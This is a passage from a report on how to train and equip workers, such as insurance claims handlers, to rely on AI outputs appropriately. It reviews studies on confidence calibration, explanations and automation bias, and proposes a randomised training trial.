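error ratio = wrong answers that fit the pattern ÷ right answers that fit the pattern

Suppose the fraud software gets 100 of 1,000 claims wrong, and 30 of those errors are among 70 claims with foreign medical reports. The coverage is 30%, and the error ratio is 30 errors to 40 correct results, or 0.75. A handler who learned to distrust the software on these claims would be alert to 30 errors, but would also doubt 40 correct results and have no warning about the other 70 errors.

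As AI models improve, there may be fewer weaknesses to teach workers about. On a set of school maths problems, the older model GPT-3.5 had five weaknesses with an error ratio of at least 0.5, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. Its successor GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11.2%. Both models are now well out of date, and two models are too few to establish a trend. But if the remaining errors become rarer and more scattered, learning a list of known weaknesses will protect workers less, and courses will go out of date with each new model.

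### Changing what the screen shows

An insurer could also improve how the AI's confidence is displayed instead of teaching its handlers about uncertainty. Fregosi and colleagues tested how much the accuracy of displayed confidence matters. They had 184 people answer 20 logic puzzles alone, then see an AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence, and then give a final answer. The AI was right half the time. On eight puzzles the labels were well calibrated, meaning that right answers were labelled high confidence and wrong answers low confidence. On seven the labels were reversed, and on the other five they were all medium.

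Accuracy rose by 20 points between the first and final answers with calibrated labels, and by 2 points with miscalibrated ones. The researchers' measure of appropriate reliance was 0.47 with calibrated labels and 0.25 with miscalibrated ones.

Miscalibrated labels made people more likely both to follow bad advice and to reject good advice. When the AI gave bad advice, the ratio of right answers people gave up to right answers they kept was 0.14 with calibrated labels and 0.46 with miscalibrated ones. The ratio of good advice rejected to good advice accepted rose from 0.54 to 6.29, so people usually ignored the AI when it gave a right answer with low confidence.

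The comparison probably exaggerates what an insurer would gain, because real confidence scores are seldom completely right or completely backwards. Everyone also saw the same labels on the same puzzles, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles. Still, people seem to have followed the labels without being able to tell which were misleading. Teaching them what calibration means would not have given them that information, but correcting the labels would have.

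Better displays can also help people who have already had training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with ChatGPT recommendations. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three other language models. Physicians who saw these scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9).

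The display therefore improved results beyond any gain from the course. But Qazi and colleagues tested the benchmark figure and the case ratings together, so either could have caused the improvement. The ratings also gave physicians something close to a second opinion, which a course could not have provided. The overall score doesn't show whether physicians got better at accepting good advice or at rejecting bad advice.

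### Explanations of the AI's answers

In the first of three studies in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), explaining the AI's answers raised people's confidence but not their accuracy. The 27 participants had to work out the missing panel in visual puzzles. They got 37.0% right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer (from 3.66 to 3.61 out of 5) but rose to 3.81 with the explanation.

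The result depends on the task. Cohen and colleagues compared forms of support by giving each one to a separate group. In one task, 100 people solved visual puzzles, and in the other, 80 people answered verbal logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right 60% of the time on both tasks.

| | AI's answer with written explanation | AI's answer with a probability for each option |
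|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles: right answers accepted | 84% | 76% |
| Visual puzzles: wrong answers corrected | 16% | 38% |
| Verbal questions: right answers accepted | 89% | 55% |
| Verbal questions: wrong answers corrected | 48% | 35% |

The differences on visual puzzles were not statistically significant. On verbal questions, people with written explanations got 72.5% right overall, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer. The group with explanations also did better than the AI alone.

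This may be because readers can compare a verbal argument with the question line by line, while a description of a visual pattern is harder to check. But the written explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the visual study and ChatGPT-5 in the verbal one, so the difference could also be due to the different models.

Other research suggests that explanations help more when they give people something to check:

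- *Sources.* *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources made people rely more on correct answers and less on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies.
- *Clues from the question.* Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced trivia players in tournaments with AI teammates. Explanations that cited specific clues helped players abandon wrong answers 12% more often. The AI agents wrote their own explanations, so those that cited clues may have been better in other ways too.
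- *Reasoning alone.* In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which tested tutors and online participants on decisions about tutoring, written reasoning increased over-reliance, while highlighting the relevant text had no significant effect.

Expertise helped somewhat in that last study. When participants saw only the AI's verdict and that verdict was wrong, tutors answered incorrectly 66% of the time and online participants 76%. An insurer might therefore get better supervision from handlers who know more about claims, even if they know no more about AI.

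Gor and colleagues' players also got regular feedback, which most claims handlers lack. They could silence an AI teammate that kept answering wrongly, and eight of the nine teams gained points by doing so, although 73% of the decisions to silence one came later than ideal. Over the tournament, the share of wrong answers on the questions they discussed with the AI fell from 28% to 18%. The players had no course on how AI works, so they may have learned when to trust it from its results, but they could also have improved by getting used to playing together.

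### Conceptual and procedural training

None of these trials compares conceptual with procedural training, and no published trial appears to do so. The longer courses and texts mixed the two. Puppart and Aru's lesson explained how ChatGPT works and gave tips for prompting it, the physicians' course covered prompting and critical evaluation, and the school workshop explained why AI makes errors and suggested habits to adopt. The control groups received less instruction or none, so even a clear benefit would not have shown which part of the training caused it.

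Some evidence suggests that a good rule can work better than people's own judgment. Cohen and colleagues calculated how people would have scored on the visual puzzles if they had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far enough apart, and otherwise kept their own. People would have answered 69.5% correctly, compared with the 60.5% they achieved when they saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. But this result was calculated afterwards, and nobody has shown that workers would follow the rule or that it would work as well with a different AI.

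In many workplaces, the alternative to teaching workers about uncertainty is no training at all. *Implementation of AI in oncology*, a systematic review, found that most projects gave users little or no formal training, including one that gave trainee surgeons a one-minute video.

An insurer could fill the gap by randomly assigning claims handlers to four groups, each with a lesson of the same length:

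1. how to operate the fraud software;
2. rules for checking its scores;
3. how and why its scores can be wrong;
4. how to operate the software, with corrected scores on the screen.

At first, the second and third groups might do equally well, since handlers can follow a rule such as the 50% threshold without knowing the reason for it. A change in the software would be a better test. Suppose a new version gives accurate scores, and the insurer shows both groups recent results in which 30 of every 100 claims scored at 30% proved fraudulent. If an investigation still costs €200 and recovers €1,000 when the claim is fraudulent, investigating a claim scored at 30% gains €100 on average. Handlers who keep using the 50% threshold would lose out on €10,000 for every 100 such claims, while those who understand the reason for it could work out that it should now be 20%.

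If the third group adjusted better than the second, that would support the claim that AI work requires conceptual understanding. If both adjusted equally well, or neither did, insurers could reasonably teach rules and update them. If the fourth group did best throughout, insurers would do better to correct the scores than to teach either kind of lesson.

The insurer would need to measure handlers' knowledge, their oversight self-efficacy, and how often they accept right scores and reject wrong ones, after the lesson and again some months later. It would also need far more people than Puppart and Aru had. If results varied as much between handlers as over-reliance did between those students, the insurer would need about 130 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between them.
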